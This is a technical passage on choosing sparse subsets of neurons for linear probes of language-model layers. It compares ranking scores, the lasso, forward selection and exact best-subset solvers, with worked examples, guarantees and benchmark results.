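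Nonconvex penalties such as SCAD and MCP avoid shrinking large weights. They rise like the L1 penalty near zero but then level off, so increasing a large weight adds no further penalty. Suppose the slope of the penalty starts at 0.3 and falls steadily to zero at a weight of 0.9. Neurons 1 and 2 can then both have their full weight of 1, which leaves no residual for the decoy to explain, so the true pair is a local minimum of the objective.

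But the decoy alone, with a weight of 1.2, is a local minimum too. The covariance of neuron 1 with the residual is then 1 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.28, just below the 0.3 needed to enter the model. The objective is 0.27 for the true pair and about 0.42 for the decoy, but an algorithm that only takes steps that lower the objective can stop at either one. Penalties of this shape make the problem NP-hard again.

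They can also be less stable. In one of Zou's simulations, with 20 examples and 3 relevant variables out of 8, SCAD's typical prediction error was about half the lasso's when the noise was low (0.22 against 0.41), but higher when the noise was three times as large (0.51 against 0.40). The adaptive lasso did better than the lasso in both cases, with errors of 0.26 and 0.37. With still more noise, the ordinary lasso was the most accurate of the three, because shrinkage helps when the data are too noisy to estimate the weights well.

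Another approach is to use the lasso only to make a shortlist, and then search the shortlist for the best subset. Zhao and Yu attribute this proposal to Osborne and colleagues and report that it found the right variables in their simulations. In the three-neuron example, any $\lambda$ below 0.7 puts all three neurons on the shortlist, and comparing the three possible pairs then identifies neurons 1 and 2. With a larger $\lambda$, the shortlist contains only the decoy, so the search cannot find neurons 1 and 2. The penalty therefore has to be weak enough to keep every relevant neuron, but a weaker penalty leaves more neurons to search.

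## What do neuron rankings and greedy selection miss?

Probing studies typically treat the choice of neurons as a ranking problem, according to Gurnee and colleagues. Rankings, forward selection and adaptive thresholding are all fast, but each can miss neurons that the best probe would use, even with unlimited data.

### Scores for single neurons

The simplest score is the mean difference. Let $P$ be the set of positive examples and $N$ the set of negative ones, with $|P|$ and $|N|$ members. If neuron $j$ has an average activation of $\bar x_j^{P}$ on the first set and $\bar x_j^{N}$ on the second, its score is

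$$s_j = \big|\,\bar x_j^{P} - \bar x_j^{N}\,\big| .$$

For an attribute with more than two values, such as grammatical case, Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute differences between every pair of class averages. Like the two-value version, this takes a single pass over the activation matrix.

The mean difference favours neurons with large activations. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on positive examples and 9 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class, while neuron B averages 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neuron A has twice the mean difference, but if activations are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies 54% of examples correctly using A and 99% using B.

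The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing by the variance within the classes, $v_j$:

$$F_j = \frac{|P|\,|N|}{n}\cdot\frac{s_j^2}{v_j} .$$

With 5,000 examples of each class, neuron A scores 100 and neuron B scores 62,500. For two classes, ranking neurons by this score gives the same order as ranking them by absolute correlation with the label.

Both scores compare only averages. Mutual information responds to any kind of dependence between a neuron and the label:

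$$I(x_j; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x_j),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(y \mid x_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the neuron's activation. With equally common labels, the score runs from 0 for an unrelated neuron to 1 for a neuron that determines the label.

Activations are continuous, so a researcher has to estimate this quantity from a finite sample. A common method uses nearest neighbours. For each example $i$, it finds the distance to the $m$-th closest activation among examples with the same label, where $m$ is a small number such as 3. It then counts how many other examples, of either label, lie within that distance. If this count is $t_i$ and $n_i$ examples share the label of example $i$, the estimate is

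$$\hat I_j = \psi(n) + \psi(m) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\psi(n_i) + \psi(t_i)\big] .$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the two classes don't overlap, every $t_i$ equals $m$, and with equally common labels the estimate is about $\log 2$, or one bit. If the neuron is unrelated to the label, $t_i$ is typically about twice $m$, so the terms cancel and the estimate is about zero. The method sorts each neuron's activations, so it takes longer than comparing averages.

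### Coefficient size in a dense probe

Another way to rank neurons is to train one probe on all of them and sort them by the absolute size of their coefficients, so that each neuron's score takes the others into account. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) call each coordinate of a layer a neuron, and they trained logistic probes on the neurons of every layer at once, up to 9,984 in total. They added the elastic-net penalty, whose L1 part favours a few focused neurons and whose ridge part spreads weight over groups.

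The ranking therefore depends on the two penalties. Durrani and colleagues choose them by comparing the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top-ranked 20% of neurons with its accuracy when it keeps only the bottom 20%. They prefer penalties that make this gap large without lowering overall accuracy much. This automates a choice that earlier work made by hand, but it favours penalties that make the information look concentrated.

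Coefficients also depend on scale: a neuron with larger activations needs a smaller coefficient, so it ranks lower.

### Adding and removing neurons in stages

At each step, forward selection adds the neuron that most improves the current probe. With squared loss, adding neuron $j$ reduces the squared error by

$$\frac{\big(r^\top x_j^{\perp}\big)^2}{\|x_j^{\perp}\|^2},$$

where $r$ is the current probe's residual and $x_j^{\perp}$ is the part of neuron $j$'s column that the selected neurons can't predict. Updating these quantities takes about one pass over the matrix per step. A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, adds the neuron with the largest $|r^\top x_j|$ instead. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, note that some authors use that name for forward selection itself.

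Most other losses have no such shortcut, so each step requires training a new probe for every remaining neuron. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) estimates that selecting 50 of the 768 coordinates in BERT's final layer would require training about 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property.

They avoid this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value $v$ of the property, such as past or present tense, they model the whole activation vector as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. To get the model for a subset of coordinates, they just delete the other entries of $\mu_v$ and the other rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

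$$p(v \mid x_S) \propto p(v)\,\mathcal N\big(x_S;\ \mu_{v,S},\ \Sigma_{v,S}\big).$$

At each step, the search adds the coordinate that gives the correct values the highest average log-probability on held-out examples. Each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two values can be a curve such as an ellipse or a parabola.

This method's weakness is that it assumes the coordinates are jointly Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two coordinates of fastText word vectors that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but aren't jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian search didn't favour them, so the researchers needed a different model to find them. The estimated information also starts to fall once enough coordinates have been added, although adding a coordinate can never reduce the true information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also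 attributes this fall to the model's poor fit. The assumption is even less suitable for MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity maps all strongly negative inputs to nearly zero, which produces a huge spike in the distribution there.

Adaptive thresholding works in the opposite direction, by removing neurons. Gurnee and colleagues train a probe on a shortlist of neurons, keep those with the largest coefficients, retrain on those alone, and repeat with ever smaller sets. One run therefore gives probes for a range of $k$ values. To save time, they shortlist the neurons with the largest mean differences. They recommend adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$, and the mean difference alone when speed matters most.

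| Method | Work needed to select $k$ of $d$ neurons |
|---|---|
| Mean difference or F-statistic | One pass over the activation matrix |
| Mutual information | One sort and neighbour search per neuron |
| Coefficient size | One probe on all $d$ neurons |
| Forward selection, squared loss | About $k$ passes over the matrix |
| Forward selection, logistic loss | About $dk$ probes |
| Gaussian greedy search | One Gaussian per class, then about $dk$ quick evaluations |
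| Adaptive thresholding | One probe per stage, on fewer neurons each time |

### Neurons that help only in combination

A neuron can be essential to the best probe and still have no relationship with the label on its own. Suppose neuron $a$ responds both to the property and to how formal the text is, while neuron $b$ responds only to formality:

$$a = s + c, \qquad b = c .$$

Here $s$ is the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and $c$ is the formality of the text, which is independent of the label and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

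Neuron $a$ alone predicts the label correctly about 63% of the time, because the variation in formality is much larger than the signal. Subtracting $b$ removes that variation, so $a - b$ gives the label exactly. Yet $b$ has zero mean difference, zero mutual information with the label, and an F-statistic no higher than chance would produce. All three rankings therefore put $b$ below every neuron with even a slight connection to the label. Adaptive thresholding could use $b$ if it started with all the neurons, but a shortlist based on mean differences removes $b$ before the first probe is trained.

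Forward selection finds the pair if it picks $a$ first. Neuron $a$ explains only 10% of the label's variance, but adding $b$ explains the other 90%. Orthogonal matching pursuit is more likely to miss $b$, since it picks the neuron with the largest absolute covariance with the residual. After both neurons are scaled to variance 1, the covariance of $b$ with the residual is only 0.3, because most of $b$ overlaps with $a$.

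Forward selection can still go wrong at its first step. The correlation of $a$ with the label is 0.32, so a third neuron with a correlation of 0.5 would enter first. If that neuron is unrelated to formality, forward selection then adds $a$, followed by $b$. It ends with a perfect probe that uses three neurons and misses the perfect probe that uses only $a$ and $b$.

The lasso fails more easily in this example. To cancel out formality, it needs weights of about 3.2 and −3 on the scaled neurons, and it penalizes such large weights heavily. By the irrepresentable condition, the lasso can never select exactly the correct pair if another neuron is unrelated to formality and has a correlation above 0.16 with the label. If the correlation is 0.2, for example, forward selection finds the pair and the lasso does not.

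Missing $b$ seriously hurts prediction, but a researcher looking for neurons that represent the property may not want $b$, because on its own it carries no information about the property. The perfect probe still gives $a$ and $b$ coefficients of equal size, so a large coefficient doesn't show that a neuron responds to the property.

### Near-copies of the same neuron

Rankings can also fill the probe with neurons that carry the same information. For example, suppose ten neurons respond to the same signal $u$, with a correlation of 0.99 between any two, and an eleventh responds to an independent signal $v$. The target is $0.8u + 0.6v$, and all the neurons and signals have variance 1.

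Each of the ten near-copies has a correlation of about 0.80 with the target, and the eleventh neuron has one of 0.6. Ranking by correlation therefore selects all ten copies before the eleventh neuron. A probe explains 64% of the variance whether it uses two copies or all ten. Forward selection also starts with a copy, but a second copy would add only 0.3 percentage points, so it adds the eleventh neuron next, and the pair explains 99%.

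With unlimited data, the lasso gives all ten copies equal weight once $\lambda$ drops below 0.80, because each has the same covariance with the residual and averaging them reduces their individual noise. The eleventh neuron enters only when $\lambda$ reaches 0.6. In a finite sample, the copies' covariances differ slightly by chance, so some copies may enter later or not at all, and the selection can change from sample to sample. If the copies are exact, the lasso can divide the weight among them in any proportion, while forward selection picks one and never adds a second.

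Coefficient ranking makes the opposite mistake from correlation ranking. A dense least-squares probe divides the weight for $u$ among the ten copies, so each gets about 0.08, compared with 0.6 for the eleventh neuron. If the target also depended on another independent neuron with a weight of 0.1, that neuron would outrank every copy, even though it would explain only about 1% of the variance, compared with more than 60% for each copy. This sensitivity to correlated features led Torroba Hennigen and colleagues to prefer selecting by performance.

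Retraining in stages helps with this. If adaptive thresholding drops five of the ten copies, the next probe gives each remaining copy a coefficient of about 0.16, and a single remaining copy would get about 0.8. But a large cut could remove all ten copies at once, before retraining can increase any of their coefficients. Smaller cuts reduce this risk but require training more probes.

A compact set can also mislead. If ten neurons carry copies of the same signal and forward selection picks only one, someone who switches that one off would leave the other nine working, and might conclude that the network doesn't use the signal. A simple precaution is to check which other neurons correlate strongly with each selected one.

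### Information that a linear probe can't use

Mutual information can rank a neuron first even though a linear probe gets nothing from it. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 on every negative example and either $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, on positive examples. The activation determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit, the maximum when the two labels are equally common. But the mean activation is 0 in both classes, so the mean difference and F-statistic are also 0.

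A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily as the activation increases, but separating the classes with this neuron requires a score that is high at both ends and low in the middle. When the probe's weight is zero, the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to the mean difference, which is zero here. The loss is convex, so zero is the best weight, and the probe does no better than guessing. The same is true of squared loss. A threshold at 0.5 would be right 75% of the time, but fitting the probe in the usual way would not find it.

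The problem can also occur in MLP neurons with the common GELU nonlinearity, even though their activations never go much below zero. A neuron whose activation is 0.5 on negative examples and either 0 or 1 on positive ones has the same property, because the probe's constant term offsets the shift.

The Gaussian probe can use such neurons because it models how much an activation varies in each class as well as its average. A set that works well for the Gaussian search may therefore be useless to a linear probe, and vice versa. If the final probe is linear, the F-statistic suits it better than mutual information does. A researcher who computes both can look for neurons with high mutual information and a low F-statistic, which may represent the property in a way no linear probe will detect.

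### The decoy again

Forward selection also fails on the three-neuron example, where the target is $x_1 + x_2$ and a decoy has a correlation of 0.6 with each of these two neurons. It selects the decoy first because the decoy alone explains 72% of the variance, while neurons 1 and 2 explain 50% each. Adding neuron 1 or neuron 2 then raises the total to 78%, whereas those two neurons together explain 100%. A third step makes the fit perfect and reduces the decoy's weight to zero, but the decoy stays selected because forward selection never removes a neuron.

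Ranking by correlation gives the same wrong pair. Coefficient ranking and adaptive thresholding both discard the decoy because they start from the full probe, whose least-squares weights for the three neurons are 1, 1 and 0. No method is best on every example. Adaptive thresholding can lose near-copies, which forward selection handles well even though it selects the decoy here.

Antverg and Belinkov point out that greedy search tries every possible set only when it chooses the first neuron. After that, the number of sets it skips grows quickly.

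*Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) proves that forward selection is certain to find the right neurons in noise-free data if every total in the irrepresentable condition stays below 1 for all combinations of signs. The decoy breaks this condition, but if its correlations were 0.4 instead of 0.6, forward selection would choose neurons 1 and 2.

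Forward selection and the lasso are therefore vulnerable to similar decoys, but the lasso has a further limitation. Soussen and colleagues show that for some matrices, neither the L1 penalty nor orthogonal matching pursuit can recover certain sets of columns, whatever the true weights are. Forward selection can recover any set of columns for at least some true weights.

Forward selection is also guaranteed to succeed when the columns pass the much stricter test for the lasso, which requires all correlations between them to be below $1/(2k-1)$. *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS* (Herzet, Soussen and colleagues, 2012) relaxes this limit when the first few selections are already correct.

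### Guarantees for rankings and forward selection

Finding the right neurons is a demanding goal. It is easier to guarantee that a method explains a good share of the variance that the best $k$ neurons would explain. When the neurons are uncorrelated, ranking by correlation with the target is optimal. Das and Kempe extend this result to correlated neurons:

$$R^2_{\text{ranking}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\; R^2_{\text{best}} .$$

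$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest variances that any weighted sum of $k$ neurons can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Both equal 1 for uncorrelated neurons. In the decoy example with $k = 2$, they are 0.4 and 1.6, so the guarantee is 25% of the best possible result. The ranking achieves 78%. A single pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99 reduces the guarantee to 0.5%.

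The guarantee for forward selection depends on how much more neurons can do together than separately. If $L$ is a set of neurons already in the probe and $S$ is a group of up to $k$ others, compare the sum of the improvements from adding each member of $S$ alone with the improvement from adding them all together. The submodularity ratio is the smallest value of this comparison:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S}\ \frac{\sum_{j\in S}\big[R^2(L\cup\{j\}) - R^2(L)\big]}{R^2(L\cup S) - R^2(L)} ,$$

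where $L$ ranges over all subsets of the neurons that forward selection chose. A ratio of 1 means that no group is worth more than the sum of its parts. In the formality example, $a$ alone explains 10% of the variance, $b$ explains none and together they explain everything, so the ratio is at most 0.1. Das and Kempe prove that

$$R^2_{\text{forward}} \;\ge\; \big(1 - e^{-\gamma}\big)\, R^2_{\text{best}} .$$

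The proof bounds the gap between the current probe and the best one. Adding all $k$ neurons of the best probe would close the gap, so one of them must close at least a fraction $\gamma/k$ of it alone. Forward selection picks a neuron that is at least as good, so each step multiplies the gap by at most $1 - \gamma/k$. After $k$ steps, at most a fraction $e^{-\gamma}$ of the original gap is left.

With $\gamma = 1$, the guarantee is 63% of the best possible result. In the decoy example, once the decoy is in the probe, adding either neuron 1 or neuron 2 would gain about 6 percentage points, while adding both would gain 28. $\gamma$ is therefore about 0.44, which lowers the guarantee to 35%. A bound that uses only the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would guarantee 14%.

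Das and Kempe tested the methods on house prices, life expectancy and synthetic data, selecting 2 to 8 of at most 29 variables so that an exhaustive search could find the optimum. Forward selection was optimal or nearly so on all three datasets. Orthogonal matching pursuit was slightly worse, followed by the lasso, and ranking by correlation did worst. On the two real datasets, the submodularity ratio $\gamma$ was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees at most about a third of the best fit. When they ignored groups of variables that would have added little to the current probe, the ratio rose to at least 0.8. These datasets have far fewer variables than a layer has neurons, and the comparison measured fit on the same data used for selection.

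Even a very low guarantee can be close to the actual result. Foster and colleagues construct a case where a probe without a constant term must output 1 on every example. With 1,000 examples, 500 columns each contain two 1s and otherwise 0s, and no two of them have a 1 in the same row. Two further columns alternate between about $+1$ and $-1$ in opposite directions, with both shifted upwards by 0.03. Adding these two columns cancels the alternation and leaves a constant, which can be scaled to fit the target exactly. Alone, each explains only 0.1% of the target's squared size, while each of the 500 others explains 0.2%.

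Forward selection therefore takes all 500 of the other columns before it fits the target exactly. After two steps it has explained 0.4% of the target, compared with the guaranteed 0.2%. Foster and colleagues report that the lasso also fails on this example. If all columns have the same length, fitting the target with the 500 columns takes only about 71% as much total absolute weight as fitting it with the pair, so the L1 penalty favours the 500.

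An older guarantee asks how many neurons forward selection needs to reach a given error. Natarajan proved such a bound in the same paper as his hardness theorem, for an algorithm that later authors recognised as forward selection. Boutsidis, Liberty and Sviridenko (2015), in *Greedy Minimization of Weakly Supermodular Set Functions*, found that the proof implicitly assumes fewer columns than rows and no redundant columns, which excludes many layers. They give a shorter proof that covers the other cases and improves the constant. If some $k$ columns have a squared error of at most $E/4$, forward selection reaches an error of $E$ with at most

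$$\left\lceil \alpha k\left(\ln\frac{\|y\|^2}{E} + \ln\frac{4}{3}\right)\right\rceil$$

columns. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 when the columns are uncorrelated and grows as some set of them becomes nearly redundant.

For five relevant neurons and an error of 1% of the target's squared size, the newer bound is 25 neurons if all neurons are uncorrelated. With the constant in Natarajan's version, it would be 208. One pair with a correlation of 0.99 raises $\alpha$ to at least 100 and the newer bound to about 2,450. A correlation of 0.999 raises the bound to about 24,500, which is more neurons than the layer contains.

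## Can the best subset be found exactly?

The best subset can often be found exactly. NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but a solver may still find the best subset for a particular dataset and prove that no other subset is better. It does this by eliminating huge groups of subsets at once instead of trying them one by one. The solver is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

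### One switch per neuron

Exact solvers give each neuron a switch $z_j$, which is 1 if the probe may use the neuron and 0 if it may not:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,z}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,\, w^\top x_i + b\big) + \frac{\tau}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_j| \le M z_j,\quad z_j \in \{0,1\},\quad \sum_j z_j \le k .$$

This is a mixed-integer problem, because the switches must be whole numbers but the weights need not be. The ridge penalty, with strength $\tau$, is optional in principle, but most recent solvers rely on it. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) used the same formulation for squared loss without the ridge penalty.

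The constant $M$ caps the size of each weight. It must be large enough to allow the best probe, but too large a value slows the solver, because the solver's bounds come from a relaxed problem in which the switches can take any value between 0 and 1. With $M = 100$, a weight of 1 requires a switch of only 0.01, so a limit of $k = 2$ would allow 200 such weights. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder show that relaxing the switches is equivalent to limiting the sum of absolute weights to $Mk$ and the size of each weight to $M$, so the relaxed problem is close to a lasso.

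The ridge penalty allows a tighter relaxation. Solvers replace $w_j^2$ with $w_j^2/z_j$, which leaves the penalty unchanged when the switch $z_j$ is 1 but doubles it when $z_j$ is 0.5. This larger penalty on partly switched-on neurons brings the relaxed loss closer to the loss of a real $k$-sparse probe.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the supports into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better probe than the best one found so far. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, describe the usual steps:

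1. Solve the relaxed problem for a group of supports. Its loss is a lower bound for every support in the group.
2. Build an actual sparse probe from the group. Its loss is an upper bound on the best possible loss.
3. Discard the group if its lower bound is no better than the best probe found so far.
4. Otherwise pick an undecided neuron and split the group in two, with the neuron switched on in one half and off in the other.

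The three-neuron example, where the target is $x_1 + x_2$ and a decoy correlates with both neurons, shows how this can correct a greedy choice. Forward selection picks the decoy and neuron 1, which leave 22% of the variance unexplained. Without neuron 1, a probe that uses both of the other neurons also leaves 22% unexplained. That is no better than the greedy choice, so we can discard every support without neuron 1. The same argument rules out every support without neuron 2. The only remaining pair is neurons 1 and 2, which fits perfectly.

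Here the lower bound came from fitting all the neurons still available. In a layer with more neurons than examples, that fit would usually be perfect and the bound would be zero, so solvers need the tighter relaxation.

### Cutting planes

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, obtain their bounds differently, and Gurnee and colleagues adopted their method for what they call optimal sparse probing. Let $c(S)$ be the lowest penalised loss of any probe with support $S$. Computing it is an ordinary convex problem with at most $k$ weights and a constant. The fitted probe leaves a residual $r$, which gives every neuron in the layer a score:

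$$g_j = \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big(\frac{1}{n}x_j^\top r\Big)^2 .$$

For every other support $S'$, it then holds that

$$c(S') \;\ge\; c(S) + \sum_{j\in S} g_j - \sum_{j\in S'} g_j .$$

The reason is that $c$ becomes a convex function of the switches once they can take values between 0 and 1. A convex function never falls below its tangents, and $-g_j$ is the slope of the tangent for neuron $j$. One small fit therefore gives a lower bound, called a cut, for every possible support. The method uses these cuts as follows:

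1. Propose a support, such as one found by the lasso.
2. Fit the weights on that support. The loss is an upper bound on the best possible loss.
3. Compute the scores $g_j$ and add the new cut to the list.
4. Find the support of at most $k$ neurons for which the cuts allow the lowest loss. That value is a lower bound on the best possible loss.
5. Stop if the lower bound has reached the loss of the best probe found so far. Otherwise propose the support from step 4 and repeat.

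With a single cut, step 4 picks the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, but with several cuts it becomes a mixed-integer linear problem. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys avoid solving this problem from scratch each time by adding the cuts to a single branch-and-bound search as it runs. Each cut is exact at the support where it was made, so the method can choose the same support twice only if that support is optimal. The procedure must therefore end after finitely many cuts, as *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) proves for squared loss, although that number can be enormous.

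In the decoy example, take $k = 2$, a loss of half the mean squared error, and $\tau = 0.25$. Starting from forward selection's answer, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Proposed support | Its loss | Lower bound after adding its cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decoy and neuron 1 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Decoy and neuron 2 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| 3 | Neurons 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two bounds are useless, because a loss can't be negative. After the third cut the bounds meet, which proves that neurons 1 and 2 are the best pair. With only three possible pairs, the method saves no work here. A stronger ridge penalty tightens the bounds. With $\tau = 1$, the first cut gives a lower bound of 0.34, compared with a best possible loss of 0.50.

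### When time runs out

A solver that stops early still returns its best probe and a lower bound. The optimality gap measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{best loss found} - \text{lower bound}}{\text{best loss found}} .$$

If the best loss found so far is 0.200 and the lower bound is 0.190, the gap is 5%, and no support has a loss below 0.190. Heuristics such as forward selection don't give such a bound for the dataset at hand. But a 5% gap is only weak evidence that the support is right, since a completely different set of neurons might have a loss of 0.195.

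Solvers often find the best support long before they can prove it is the best, so a probe can be good even when the gap is large. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder saw this on a diabetes dataset with 350 rows and 64 columns, where the solver found the optimum in a very small fraction of the total time. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys also report that their method spends much of its time raising the lower bound.

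Fast approximate methods are useful even to a researcher who wants an exact answer, because they can give the solver a good starting point. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder tested this on synthetic data with 30 rows and 2,000 columns. When the solver started from the answer of a fast approximate method, it found better probes in under 300 seconds than it found from scratch in 500.

### How large can the problem be?

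For many years, standard software could find the exact best subset from only about 30 columns. In 2015, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder solved problems with hundreds of columns and thousands of rows, and proved the solutions optimal, within minutes. With thousands of columns and 50 or 100 rows, they found near-optimal solutions in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality.

Current solvers can handle matrices the size of a language-model layer. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, speed up the calculation of lower bounds, and proved optimality in all four of these cases:

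| Data | Rows | Columns | $k$ | Time to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, numerical target | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 79 seconds |
| Synthetic, yes-or-no label | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 626 seconds |
| Response to cancer drugs, numerical target | 822 | 2,300 | 5 | 41 seconds |
| Dorothea, a drug-discovery dataset, yes-or-no label | 1,150 | 91,598 | 15 | 91 seconds |

General-purpose commercial solvers do much worse at this scale. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports results on a similar synthetic problem with 16,000 columns, which its own solver finished in 151 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi still had a gap of 100% after two hours, and another, MOSEK, ran out of memory.

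Two other solvers from 2026 use graphics processors to work on many branches at once. Lucas and colleagues ran theirs on problems with 10,000 rows and 100,000 columns. Liu and Lodi (2026) report in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* that processing branches in batches is up to one or two orders of magnitude faster than processing them one at a time. Batching also closed the optimality gap on difficult cases where the slower version could not. *El0ps* (2025) provides an exact Python solver for the version of the problem that penalises each non-zero weight.

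More data can make the search easier. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys generated yes-or-no labels from 30 of 1,000 columns. With few examples, their method made thousands of cuts and hit its three-minute limit, but with many it needed fewer than twenty and finished in seconds. When the data clearly favour one support, the solver can quickly rule out the others. The 10,000 examples in each compound-word dataset therefore help exact search as well as statistical accuracy.

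These results don't show that a real layer would be equally easy. In the synthetic matrices, neighbouring columns have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, so most pairs are almost uncorrelated. The neurons in a real layer may be far more correlated, and Bertsimas, King and Mazumder found that stronger correlations led to longer running times.

When proving that a subset is optimal would take too long, some methods look for a near-optimal one without a proof. *Parsimonious Subset Selection for Generalized Linear Models with Biomedical Applications* (2026) treats the switches as continuous numbers that must add up to $k$, and adjusts them gradually. Adaptive best-subset selection (abess) repeatedly swaps the selected variables that contribute least for the unselected ones that look most useful, and keeps a swap if the loss falls. It also chooses the number of variables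 automatically. Like other fast methods, abess can fail. For example, if it starts from the decoy and neuron 1, it tries to replace neuron 1 with neuron 2, gains nothing and stops. Trying every possible swap would find the right pair by replacing the decoy with neuron 2.

### What a certificate covers

For optimal sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b))$, which is zero for examples that the probe classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. If the solver finishes in time, it proves only that no other support among the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences has a lower hinge loss on the training examples, at the chosen strength of the ridge penalty. Gurnee and colleagues then fit a logistic probe on the selected neurons, and the proof doesn't cover that probe's loss or its accuracy on new text.

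The ridge penalty can change which support is best. In the decoy example with $k = 2$, neurons 1 and 2 are the best pair only while $\tau$ is below about 1.66. Above that, an exact solver would correctly certify a pair that includes the decoy as the best. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights so small that the neurons' overlap hardly affects the loss, and the best support is then the $k$ neurons with the largest covariance with the target. For logistic or hinge loss with balanced classes, these are the top $k$ neurons in the mean-difference ranking. This is a concern for probing because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the penalty often has to be fairly high for the solver to finish quickly.

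The shortlist excludes even more, leaving 537 million sets of eight neurons out of the $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ in the whole layer. In the cancellation example, the filter removes the formality neuron, which the perfect pair needs. The solver can then prove that a much worse pair is the best on the shortlist.

After solving the shortlist, we can check it by computing the scores $g_j$ for the whole layer, which takes little computation. In the cancellation example, the formality neuron would have a positive score if the shortlist's best probe used its partner, because it overlaps with what that probe leaves unexplained. The scores also give a lower bound on the loss of every support in the layer, which is the loss of the shortlist's best probe plus the scores of its neurons minus the $k$ largest scores in the layer. Liu and colleagues use a similar calculation inside their solver. If the bound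 is close to the probe's loss, filtering has raised the loss only slightly, if at all. With a weak ridge penalty, however, the bound may be negative, which makes it uninformative. The solvers described above may also make such a small shortlist unnecessary.

### Is the best subset the right target?

The subset that fits the training data best may not predict best on new data, because searching so many subsets can fit noise by chance. The lasso's shrinkage limits this overfitting.

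Bertsimas, King and Mazumder found that best-subset selection usually predicted better than the lasso. One set of simulations had 500 examples and 100 columns, 10 of them relevant, and the correlation between neighbouring columns was 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. They chose each method's settings on separate validation data. Best-subset selection was the most accurate in nearly every case and selected far fewer irrelevant columns than the lasso. The lasso did slightly better in some simulations with 30 examples, 1,000 columns and a lot of noise.

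Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani replied in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) that these simulations had unrealistically little noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the noise-free target divided by the variance of the noise. Even a perfect model can explain only SNR/(1 + SNR) of the target's variance. Hastie et al. said the earlier simulations used ratios of about 2 to 10, at which a perfect model would explain 67% to 91% of the variance. They considered 20% more typical of noisy observational data, and tested ratios from 0.05 to 6.

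The lasso was more accurate at low ratios and best-subset selection at high ones. The point where they crossed depended on the amount of data. The crossover values here are for a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring columns:

| Examples | Columns | Relevant columns | SNR above which best subset beat the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | About 1.22 (55% explainable) |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | About 0.42 (30% explainable) |
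| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | Often none up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Often none up to 6 |

The last two rows may understate how well best-subset selection performs, because Hastie and colleagues gave Gurobi only three minutes for each value of $k$. With 1,000 columns, it proved optimality for an average of fewer than 2 of the 50 values. In the 500-example setting, it proved optimality for about 18 of the 50, and a full set of probes took two hours, compared with 0.009 seconds for the lasso.

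Forward selection predicted about as well as best-subset selection throughout. Hastie and colleagues explain that it had done poorly in the earlier study because its number of variables was chosen by a formula, while the other methods were tuned on validation data. The most accurate method was the relaxed lasso, which mixes the lasso's weights with weights refitted on the same columns without a penalty. Validation data determine the mixture, so the relaxed lasso can shrink the weights heavily when the data are noisy and hardly at all when they aren't. But the differences in explained variance were small, and Hastie and colleagues recommend methods that are easy to compute.

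Later work supports the main pattern. In simulations with 75 examples and 75 or 150 columns, *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) found best-subset selection the most accurate at very high signal-to-noise ratios. In its larger simulations, which left out best-subset selection because it took too much computation, ridge regression was the most accurate at low ratios. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that adding a ridge penalty to best-subset selection reduces overfitting when the signal is weak. The penalty that speeds up exact solvers can therefore improve their predictions too, as long as it isn't strong enough to bring in decoys.

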